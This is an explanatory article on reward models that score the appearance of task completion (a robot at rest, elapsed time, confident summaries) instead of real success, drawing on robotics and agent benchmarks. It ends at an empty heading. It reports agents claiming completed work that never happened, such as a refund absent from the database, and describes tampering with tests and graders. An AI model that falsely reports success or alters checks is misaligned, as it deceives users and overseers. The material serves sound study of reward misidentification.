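# Reward models that reward the appearance of being finished instead of actual task completion

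## Reward models, task success and the signs that accompany it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how well a robot or language model has carried out a task. Engineers use one when checking every result by hand would be impractical. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes robot-learning experiments that each produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, and notes that developers usually assume the model's assessment of an attempt is correct. However, a finished task usually comes with certain signs, such as a robot that has stopped moving or a message saying that everything is in order, and a reward model can give high scores to those signs even when the task is unfinished.

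*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told to wipe a stain off a table and sweeps a rag across the surface but leaves the stain. The paper points out that a score based on motion, elapsed time or likeness to successful videos would still rise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's software agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, when the airline's database has no record of this. The paper gives this as an example of a failure that nobody notices until later, because the conversation looks resolved.

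A scorer that receives only the video or only the transcript can easily find signs of success, but the evidence of failure is small, hidden or missing. The video shows a moving arm, a rag, a plausible wiping motion and a calm last frame. The stain occupies a small patch of that frame, and the arm may hide it. In the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built from real robot recordings, over a third of the single-camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. The transcript contains the customer's request, the agent's messages, and the agent's calls to the airline's software with the replies. It may not state that the refund does not exist, in which case the evidence of failure is the absence of the call that would have issued it.

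### Policies, trajectories and scorers

The policy is the system being trained or judged. It chooses a robot's movements or a language model's words and actions. A language-model policy that acts through software tools is usually called an agent. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, either the video frames or the messages, tool calls and results. The task state is the set of facts in the world or the database that decide whether the task is done, such as whether the stain is gone or the refund exists. In simulators and test databases, a program can read the task state directly. tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation used for much of Advani's data, scores an attempt 1 if the final state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise.

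Outside such settings, somebody has to write or learn a reward for each task. A hand-written reward for putting a bowl on a plate might combine the distance between the two with a check that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. The effort grows with every new task, so robotics has moved toward learned models that take the instruction as input and score any task.

These learned models differ in what they output. A success detector indicates only whether the task was done. *PAKT* (2026), a study of robot assembly, uses a simple detector, an image classifier trained separately for each task. The classifier turns the current camera pictures into a number between 0 and 1, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever that number exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A progress model estimates at each moment how much of the task the policy has achieved, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang,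 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, consider this harder because progress depends on earlier events as well as the current picture. In a counting task in *MemoryVAM* (2026), for example, the robot must pick up a toy a set number of times, and the later rounds can begin from scenes that look much like the earlier ones.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether an attempt succeeded, without special training for that job. Advani's judges read a trajectory and reported whether the task was complete, yes or no, with a confidence score. When developers train or filter on such verdicts, the judge acts as a reward model, and its mistakes have the same consequences.

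Developers use reward model scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the policy to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. In selection, they have the policy produce several attempts or candidate actions and keep the one that scores highest. In filtering, they save high-scoring attempts as examples for later training. A mistaken score produces one bad result in selection and places a failed attempt among the training examples in filtering. In reinforcement learning, the policy can repeat the mistake many times and drift toward whatever earned the score. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the accuracy a reward model needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it. Selection and filtering require only that the scores rank whole attempts correctly.

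### Learning a score from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, state it for trajectories. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to trajectory $\tau$, summed over its steps, then the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

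$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The formula then gives a probability of 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or about 0.73, that the person prefers B. If the person preferred B, training raises that probability by widening the gap between the scores, and a gap of 3 brings it to 0.95. If the person preferred A, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, training pushes the scores the other way. Training repeats this over all the labelled pairs to find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

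The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101 and 102 would give the same 0.73. A reward learned this way has no built-in level that means "done", and Liang and colleagues caution that its values are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons. The formula also doesn't include why the person preferred B, so any feature of the trajectory that separates the preferred attempts from the others can produce the difference in scores.

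### Two measures of a scorer

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two successful attempts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three failed attempts 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. It ranks the success higher in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure. The exception is the failure at 0.7, which outranks the success at 0.6. The detector's AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means failures tend to score higher than successes.

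AUROC measures how well a detector ranks successes above failures, regardless of how high the scores are. A detector that gave every success 0.95 and every failure 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, and it would always pick a success from several attempts if there was one. But with the cut-off of 0.85 used in *PAKT*, every failure would receive the full reward.

Balanced accuracy, which applies to yes-or-no verdicts, is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, and 0.5 is again the level of guessing. It prevents a scorer from doing well just by favouring the more common answer. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to detect robot failures. On a sample of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures correctly but only 2 of the successes, so its two accuracies were 1.000 and 0.067 and its balanced accuracy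 was 0.53. Its developers had reported a plain accuracy of 80.6% on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes, where always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7%.

RoboFAC-7B tends to err by being too strict. A detector that called everything a success would also score 0.5, so finding out whether a scorer gives credit too freely requires looking at its accuracy on failures separately.

### Completion cues

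A completion cue is a sign that usually accompanies success but is not itself success. Tien and colleagues call features of this kind nuisance variables. They don't affect the true reward, but they can correlate with features that do, either because both share a cause or because of bias in data collection. Completion cues can arise in both ways. Finishing a job causes a robot to let go and withdraw, and a camera operator who stops filming at the moment of success makes the last frame a sign of it. Agents can also produce a cue by saying that they are done.

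| Cue | Origin | Why it accompanies success | When it appears without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at rest or withdrawn | Physical | The arm has nothing left to do | The policy stalls or gives up |
| Elapsed time | Recording procedure | Demonstrations advance steadily toward the goal | The robot hesitates, or undoes its own work |
| End of the recording | Recording procedure | The operator stops filming at success | A time limit expires |
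| Status field set to success | Claim by the policy | The agent fills it in on finishing | The agent fills it in the same way every time |
| Confident summary | Claim by the policy | There is a result to describe | The agent describes what it meant to do |
| Closing phrase | Claim by the policy | It is the normal way to end a completed request | It is the normal way to end any request |

Sometimes the rules of an experiment tie a physical cue to success. In *Pay attention!* (2018), a study of robots picking up and pushing objects, an attempt counted as successful only if the robot did the task and then returned to its starting position, so every success in the data ends with the arm withdrawn. In other settings, a stationary robot may indicate failure. *Robometer* (2026), which describes a general-purpose robotic reward model, lists among its failure cases robots that stall or stop before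 completing the task. Motion is also a physical cue, because a correct wiping movement with a rag normally goes together with a clean table.

Cues that come from the recording process are easy to overlook because nobody adds them on purpose. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods that learn from successful demonstrations often assume that later frames are closer to completion. *MemoryVAM* trains its signal for when a robot should stop by treating the final frames of demonstrations as positive examples and earlier frames as negative ones, so nobody has to label each step. But recordings of a policy's own attempts can end before the task is complete. *Event2Reward* (2026) shows four real attempts to put an object into a container, including a tape roll into a drawer and a plush toy into a fabric bag. In each, the robot lifts the object to or toward the container but is still holding it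 outside when the recording ends. In one set of robot recordings in *FailBench*, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts, so a long video there even suggests that the attempt failed.

A policy can claim completion in more or less structured ways. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents write a status of success or fail to a database when they stop. Advani found that two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so the field is worthless as evidence for those designs. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives robot-controlling agents a "done" command that records their claim to have completed the task, while a hidden program separately checks the physical outcome. A summary is less structured but still makes statements that can be checked. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy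 cases, reports that 233 of 717 summaries clearly claiming completion came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Closing phrases, which appear in the agent's last message, are only a style of wording and take almost no effort to produce. Advani identified claims of completion by word patterns that include "successfully", "all set" and "has been" followed by a verb.

### False credit, false success and tampering

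A reward model gives false credit when it gives a failed attempt a success-level score. The threshold for such a score depends on the model's scale. Liang and colleagues examined failed attempts in which the robot's motion had no effect or broke a condition of the task. For some models, half or more of these attempts had a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task. In an informal review of detectors' mistakes, Navasardyan and colleagues found that a model had judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

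False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the task state shows that it did not. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, where the agent admits it could not do the job or hands the customer to a human. He finds that false success makes up nearly half of the failures in tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks. *RoboRSI* (2026) calls the robotics equivalent "premature completion", an episode in which the agent declares success but the simulator reports failure.

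False credit and false success can each occur without the other. The robot with the rag claims nothing, so a high score for its attempt is only false credit. The airline agent's message is a false success even if the scorer checks the database and gives it zero. Both errors occur when an LLM judge accepts the message as true.

Tampering with a test or grader is different from false credit. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might tamper by deleting the test that fails or altering the script that reports the results. With false credit, the grader is intact but scores the work wrongly, possibly for a policy that made no attempt to mislead anyone, so protecting the grader's files from the agent does not prevent it. AppWorld's status field is a borderline case. If a developer rewarded every "success" in that field, an agent could collect the reward by writing the word. The agent would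 have altered nothing that was off limits, because the field exists for it to fill in. The fault would lie in basing the reward on the agent's claim instead of the result.

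## Why a learned reward can prefer the sign of success to success

A person who labels an attempt looks at the result, so success determines the label. Success also tends to produce a completion cue, such as an arm at rest. If the training recordings capture both the result and the cue, a reward model can match the labels by using either one or both.

```
                 ┌──►  label on the attempt
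task achieved ───┤
                 └──►  completion cue (the robot comes to rest)
```

In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from the cue, the arm being at rest, to the label. If someone halted the robot halfway through the task, the arm would be at rest but the correct label would still be "failure". In the recordings, however, the cue and the label are correlated, and the model is trained only on the recordings. Tien and colleagues draw a diagram of this kind for preference data, adding noise in people's choices and features that affect the true reward but that the model cannot observe. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar graph for written answers, with length or style in place of the robot's stillness.

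A cue can closely match the success labels, as in this invented example. A robot makes 1,000 attempts to wipe a table. All 500 successes end with the arm at rest. Of the 500 failures, 450 end with the arm still moving when time runs out, and 50 end with it at rest because the policy stalled. A reward that gives 1 to a resting arm and 0 to a moving one classifies all 500 successes and 450 of the failures correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 1.00 and 0.90, is also 0.95, as is its AUROC if ties count as half. These scores are high even though the reward counts all 50 stalled attempts as successes.

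Engineers usually check a reward model on held-out data, which are attempts they set aside before training. If those attempts come from the same recordings, about 5% of them will again be failures at rest, and the stillness reward will be about 95% accurate. A reward that looks for the stain but misjudges 5% of attempts would have the same accuracy.

The difference appears when the mix of attempts changes. Suppose the policy learns to stop every time, and cleans the table in 200 of its next 1,000 attempts. The stillness reward gives the maximum score to all 1,000, so its accuracy drops to 20% and its AUROC to 0.5, and the policy earns no extra reward for cleaning. The reward that checks for the stain would still be right about 95% of the time, if its errors were unrelated to stillness.

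### Reward misidentification

Tien and colleagues were the first to systematically study this problem in rewards learned from preferences. In their terms, "reward misidentification" occurs when a learned reward has low test error, but reinforcement learning that maximises it produces behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward.

The researchers chose simulated tasks with a known true reward so they could label the data themselves and check the final behaviour. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers started from an expert policy and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave them 324 attempts of widely varying quality. They compared every pair, 52,326 in total, and marked the attempt with the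 higher true reward as the winner. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

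In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher total than it gave the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4. The training had succeeded in maximising the wrong reward, so weak reinforcement learning does not explain these results.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, high speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, and the learned reward had a small positive weight on speed. Spinning took the speed far beyond the usual range, so even this small weight produced a large score.

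The error in Feeding involved a feature that does matter. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side of the mouth the spoon is on. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where the distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. If positions in front of the mouth are positive, a spoon that moves from 20 cm to 10 cm to 0 improves by both measures. If it continues to −10 cm, the distance grows again, but the signed difference keeps falling. The learned reward favoured lower signed differences, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

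In Reacher, the nuisance variables, or "distractor" features, include the joint angles and speeds. Removing them drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the confusion came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Itch Scratching still failed without distractors, even with more data and a larger network. It improved sharply with an added input that marked each successful scratch, so the reward model did not have to infer success.

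The cues in this study were velocities and distances. None of the learned rewards gave credit for stopping, and the one in Reacher favoured constant motion. The closest parallel to a completion cue comes from a separate Feeding experiment, in which the reward model could not observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had the food information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts even though it could not observe the food either, so the missing information impaired reward learning and not control of the robot.

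Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of which reward would work better. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. In another comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the attempts used for reward learning, but less closely on the attempts that the new policy produced.

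### A case where the cue is stillness

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six simple grid-world tasks for offline learning, where the reward model works from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. In three of the tasks, stopping is a misleading sign of success. The agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell, and the water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts arrival, although stopping anywhere would calm it. The other three tasks link the goal to a usual position or colour.

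The recordings came from a nearly random policy, an expert policy and one in between. The researchers limited low-scoring attempts to 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures are expensive. This also leaves fewer attempts from which a model could learn that calm water and arrival are different.

In a water task with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning from 300 comparisons gave an average return of 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83 over five runs. The spread is wide because some runs learned the real goal and others learned the misleading one, so a developer who ran the procedure once could get either.

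Chen and colleagues tried to reduce these failures with IMPEC, a method in which the learner chooses which attempts a person should compare. IMPEC picks the attempt whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty and inserts it into an ordered list. It then infers further preferences from the order, so an attempt that beats the fifth on the list also beats the sixth. With the same budget of 300, IMPEC averaged 17.65 on the lava task, with a standard deviation of 1.97. The evidence for an improvement is modest, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10 on the three water tasks. Two older methods, which choose pairs one at a time, did not differ reliably from ordinary learning on any of the six tasks.

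Tien and colleagues had less success with a different kind of querying. Over 50 rounds, they collected new attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with old attempts, and updated both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward's test error stayed very low. New queries can therefore fail to correct a reward even when they include the behaviour it has encouraged.

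### When more data helps

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary learning could match IMPEC's consistency with ten times as much data, but some runs still failed with six times as much. In the earlier study by Tien and colleagues, the effect of more data varied by task. When the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success in Itch Scratching rose only from 0 to 1.3%. In Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward clearly favoured the bad policy only with the smallest dataset.

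Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which comparisons are enough to determine how much better one answer is than another. A central condition, which they call latent positivity, is that every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of occurring. The table-wiping data do not meet it:

| | Arm at rest | Arm moving |
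|---|---|---|
| Table clean | 500 | 0 |
| Table not clean | 50 | 450 |

No attempt combines a clean table with a moving arm, so the data cannot determine what such an attempt is worth. An extra assumption can settle this, for instance that stillness adds the same amount to the score whatever the result. That assumption helps only because the data include the 50 failures at rest. Without them, the arm would be still in exactly the recordings where the table was clean, and no amount of similar data could separate the effects of the two. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses "partial identifiability" for this general problem, in which the recovered reward may differ from the intended one and fail when used.

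Even when the training data includes examples where two correlated features differ, a reward model can confuse the features if those examples are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used written answers scored separately for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on test data with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data where the correlation was negative. Both features contributed to the true reward, so the experiment shows a model confusing the contributions of two real causes. In the full dataset, the scores have a correlation of 0.63, well within the range where the problem appeared.

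Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated robot tasks in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within each training task. A reward model that learned the pulling task from images was 100% accurate on held-out comparisons. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, so it almost always chose the smaller cube. On the task of picking up a cube, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

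Training on four tasks together raised accuracy after the colour swap to 58.7% for pulling and 53.3% for picking up, because the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. This kind of better coverage may be harder to get for completion cues. Robots usually stop when they have succeeded, whatever the task, so pooling tasks would often repeat the correlation between stopping and success.

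Hwang and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method separates the part of the model's internal description that matches the stated reason and trains that part to account for the preference. In the four-task image experiment, accuracy after the swap was at least 96% on every task. Reasons also made extra comparisons more useful. In a two-task version without images, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 57.3% to 69.3% with ordinary learning, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with reasons. A program generated all of these reasons, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

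### Why the weight on a cue can persist

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, more data from the same source does not remove a model's reliance on a cue. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to scores computed from the language model's own probabilities. In the proof, each score is a weighted sum of features, some that determine quality and others that only accompany it.

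Let $m$ be the winner's lead in score and $\beta$ a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. While the leads are small, the loss that training tries to reduce is approximately

$$\text{constant} + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\left(m - \frac{2}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The approximate loss is lowest when $m = 2/\beta$, so training pulls every winner toward the same lead, whether it was slightly better or much better. Suppose $\beta = 1$, so the target lead is 2. The winner is better by 1 unit of quality in half the comparisons and by 3 in the other half. The winner is always at rest and the loser is always moving. A weight of 2 on stillness alone produces a lead of exactly 2 every time. With quality alone, the best weight is 0.8, which produces leads of 0.8 and 2.4. The approximation therefore favours putting all the weight on stillness, and more comparisons in the same proportions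 would not change that. The approximation exaggerates the effect because it is accurate only for small leads, and the exact loss would leave some weight on quality. But it shows why a cue that differs by the same amount in every comparison helps reduce the loss.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a cue gains weight. Winners may have more of it on average, as in this example, or differences in the cue may correlate with differences in quality. Both depend on the proportions in the data, not the amount of data.

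Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which unlimited data can determine the difference in reward. Their result concerns what could be learned from the data in principle, while the DPO theorem concerns where training settles if it makes only modest changes to a weighted sum, so the two need not conflict. Experiments with neural networks suggest that the theorem's prediction can hold more widely. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, reports that accuracy on a test with the usual correlation reversed stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

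To remedy this, the researchers add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. Training treats a randomly chosen answer in each pair as the winner. Suppose that $\beta$ is again 1 and the model gives the answer with the cue a lead of 2. The loss is 0.13 when that answer wins and 2.13 when it loses, for an average of 1.13. With no lead, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore shrinks the lead, and since the answers are equally good, it does so by reducing the weight on the cue.

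Ordinary preference data tend to lack such pairs. In the table-wiping example, comparing a success with a failure never counts against stillness, because the successful arm is always at rest, while the failed one is either moving or at rest. The useful comparisons are the 22,500 possible pairs of a failure at rest and a failure in motion, but a labeller who cares only about the result would have no preference in any of them.

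In the neural-network test, making ties 25% of the training data raised accuracy to around 70% once the set reached 32,000 comparisons. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Tie Learning* that the choice of ties matters. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, so they selected the ties whose answers the model scored furthest apart. In a task where a small language model recommends hotels, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, versus 74.6% for 500 random ones.

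These experiments used irrelevant hotel details and emojis as cues, although the post names "apparent success" as a feature that ties might address. It also notes that equally good pairs can be hard to find. A judge who mistakes a confident failure for a success would not recognise it as equal to a plain failure. If the judge is slightly biased toward the cue, asking them to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers could even increase the weight on that cue.

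Using several labellers with different biases may help. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can then recover the features that matter, provided that every labeller responds to all of those features and that no irrelevant feature influences everyone. An irrelevant feature that influences every labeller looks the same as a real cause, so if everyone who labels robot videos takes a motionless arm as a sign of success, adding more labellers of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. The paper also proves a result for cues that developers can measure, such as answer length, but it preserves only features that are statistically independent of the measured cue. Success is not independent of a completion cue, so that guarantee would not protect it.

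## Training labels that pay for elapsed time or for the end of an episode

Misleading cues can also enter a reward model through its labels. Paying people to mark how far a task has advanced in every frame is expensive, so developers of progress models usually compute the labels from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$. For example, in a 50-frame video of a robot putting a cup on a plate, frame 10 gets 0.2 and frame 50 gets 1. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as 0 for the starting scene and 1 for a scene that satisfies the goal, and treats an expert's demonstration as advancing from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

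A model could predict these labels without error on every frame of every demonstration, without using the images, by outputting the fraction of the video that has elapsed. It would need the video's length, but many training procedures reveal this by sampling a fixed number of frames from each video. If that number is 16, the fourth frame always has the label 0.25.

A model that judged only the picture would have a higher error than one that predicted the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed. Suppose the robot grasps the cup at frame 25 in two demonstrations, but one lasts 50 frames and the other 100 because the operator was slow to put the cup down. Two nearly identical pictures then have the labels 0.5 and 0.25. The best single prediction for both is 0.375, which has a squared error of about 0.016 each time, while the elapsed fraction matches both labels exactly. Training that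 minimises the error therefore favours tracking elapsed time over judging the picture.

The rule also gives the last frame a label of 1 whatever it shows. If the operator stops recording while the cup is still in the gripper, a picture of a held cup is labeled as a finished task. If the operator pauses for 10 of the 50 frames, the label rises by 0.2 while nothing happens. The usual test of a progress model does not reveal the problem, because it checks whether later frames score higher. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass this test.

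Some recent systems still base their labels on time. *Motus2* (2026), which describes a model for dexterous robot manipulation, cuts each successful recording into segments and labels each segment with its length divided by the time remaining when it starts. In a recording of 100 steps, a 10-step segment gets 0.1 if it starts at step 0, 0.2 if it starts at step 50, and 1 if it starts at step 90. Segments from failed attempts get the same numbers with a minus sign. The model therefore has examples in which time passes without reward, but the same mistake gets −0.1 at the start of a recording and −1 at the end.

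### Rewinding videos to imitate failure

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the easily obtained time labels while preventing the model from just measuring elapsed time. Their reward model estimates progress from the video so far and a written instruction, and this estimate serves as the reward when a robot learns a new task. They trained the model on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings.

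If $R(o_{1:t}, z)$ is the model's estimate after frames 1 to $t$ with instruction $z$, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

The left-hand sum contains the time labels. The right-hand sum uses videos of a different task, where the correct progress is 0 in every frame. The model therefore has to use the pictures to distinguish videos that match the instruction from those that don't. But a model that output elapsed time for matching videos and 0 for the rest would still have zero loss, and it would give the highest score to the last frame of a failed attempt at the right task.

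The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that usually receives a position code with each input to mark its place in the sequence. It needs the order of the frames because pushing and pulling can produce the same frames in opposite orders. However, with a code on every frame, the model can "cheat", as the paper puts it, by reading progress off the codes. The researchers therefore added a code to the first frame only. This makes it harder for the model to learn to track elapsed time, but it could still do so in principle. At each frame it has access only to that frame and the earlier ones, so the first frame makes up a shrinking share of its input, and the model could use that share to count frames.

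Rewinding makes the clock give wrong answers. The researchers cut a demonstration at a random frame $i$, discard the rest, and append the preceding frames in reverse order. If the cut comes just as the robot grasps a cup, the edited video looks like a robot that took hold of the cup and then dropped it. The label for the $t$-th rewound frame is $(i-t)/T$. Suppose a demonstration has 10 frames, the cut is at frame 6, and the edit rewinds three frames:

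| Position in the edited video | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame shown | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Label | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Output of a clock | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Frame 5 now appears at two positions with the same label, so the label depends on the picture rather than its position. The clock's squared errors on the last three frames are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. During training, each video had an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound videos, the edit reversed only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that came close to success.

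Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the model on 17 unseen tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They measured how closely the reward rose with time in successful demonstrations. They also collected six attempts at each task by partly trained policies: two failures, two near-successes and two successes. A good reward model should score the failures lowest and the successes highest. Both measures are rank correlations, for which 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average difference in reward between neighbouring groups.

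| Version of the model | Reward rises with time in demonstrations | Groups in the right order | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Without rephrased instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Without demonstrations from the robot's own setting | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

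Adding position codes to every frame improved the results on demonstrations but worsened the ranking of attempts, as one would expect if the model relied more on elapsed time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input. Removing rewinding hurt the ranking more than adding position codes did. But so did removing the extra wordings of each instruction, which are unrelated to failure, so part of the loss may come from the model being less robust in general. All versions that had learned from the robot's own setting had a correlation of at least 0.99 on the training demonstrations, so that figure could not have shown the difference in ranking.

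Later developers have used the same idea. According to *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, Robometer also rewinds videos, and RynnValue changes the order of frames and learns from time differences that can be positive or negative.

Rewinding still allows another shortcut. A model could add one step whenever the motion runs forward and subtract one whenever it runs backward, which would fit both the original and the rewound videos. The count would go down when a cup is dropped, because a drop resembles a grasp in reverse, but it would still go up when a rag is moved through all the usual wiping motions without removing the stain.

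### A robot that stands still

If a robot lifts a cup halfway through its task and then freezes until time runs out, its progress should stay at about 0.5. Rewound videos contain no direct example of this, because their labels change at every frame. Any pauses in the original demonstrations train the model to do the opposite, because the labels keep rising during them. A model trained on rewound videos may still handle stalls correctly. In one unsuccessful simulated attempt to push a button, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that the reward reflected partial progress when the arm got stuck nearby. But this is one example, and they did not measure stalls separately.

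Ma and colleagues found that a model's progress estimates can follow elapsed time even without training on time labels. They gave robot videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, and asked what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising numbers, whatever the quality of the attempt. The researchers suspect that its earlier training on ordered video led it to use frame order as a cue.

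Their method, Generative Value Learning, shuffles the frames before asking the model for percentages. The prompt identifies the first frame of the original video as a starting point, because many robot videos would be just as plausible in reverse. The researchers then use a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure how well the percentages recover the true order. If the robot freezes for a long time, the correlation drops because the model can't put the near-identical frames in order.

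This gives a rough success detector that accepts an attempt if the correlation is above 0.5. Ma and colleagues tried it on six simulated two-armed tasks, with 1,000 attempts per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time. Its accuracy was 71%, and 71% of the attempts it accepted were successes. With one worked example in the prompt, these figures rose to 75% and 85%. Without shuffling, the correlations for successes and failures had largely the same distribution.

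A correlation for a whole video measures how orderly the attempt looks, which can differ from whether it worked. A robot that moves steadily to the wrong place can score well because its frames are easy to sort, while a successful robot that pauses or is hard to see on camera may score badly. DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, had an average correlation of −0.01, and many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or hidden objects. Ma and colleagues also warn that the measure suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, and that wiping and stirring may be hard to judge.

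*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes stalls in the training data. It builds its progress model on a world model, a network trained to predict how scenes develop. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the training data are short stretches of video with $t/T$ labels, in which the frames may stay in their original order, repeat or run backward. If frame 5 of 10 appears four times in a row, its label is 0.5 each time, while labels based on elapsed time would rise to 0.8. The model therefore trains on direct examples of time passing without progress.

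But a repeated frame is an exact copy, while a real stalled arm may tremble or keep nudging an object. The copied scenes also come from successful demonstrations, so they show a robot pausing on the way to success. *Event2Reward* similarly objects that repeating or reversing frames cannot add failure states missing from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues collected 800 imperfect attempts with human-labelled frames to test their model, and it outperformed the other models they compared. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses annotated retries for a similar purpose, where the value should drop around a failed attempt and rise again when the robot recovers.

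### Labels for real stalls

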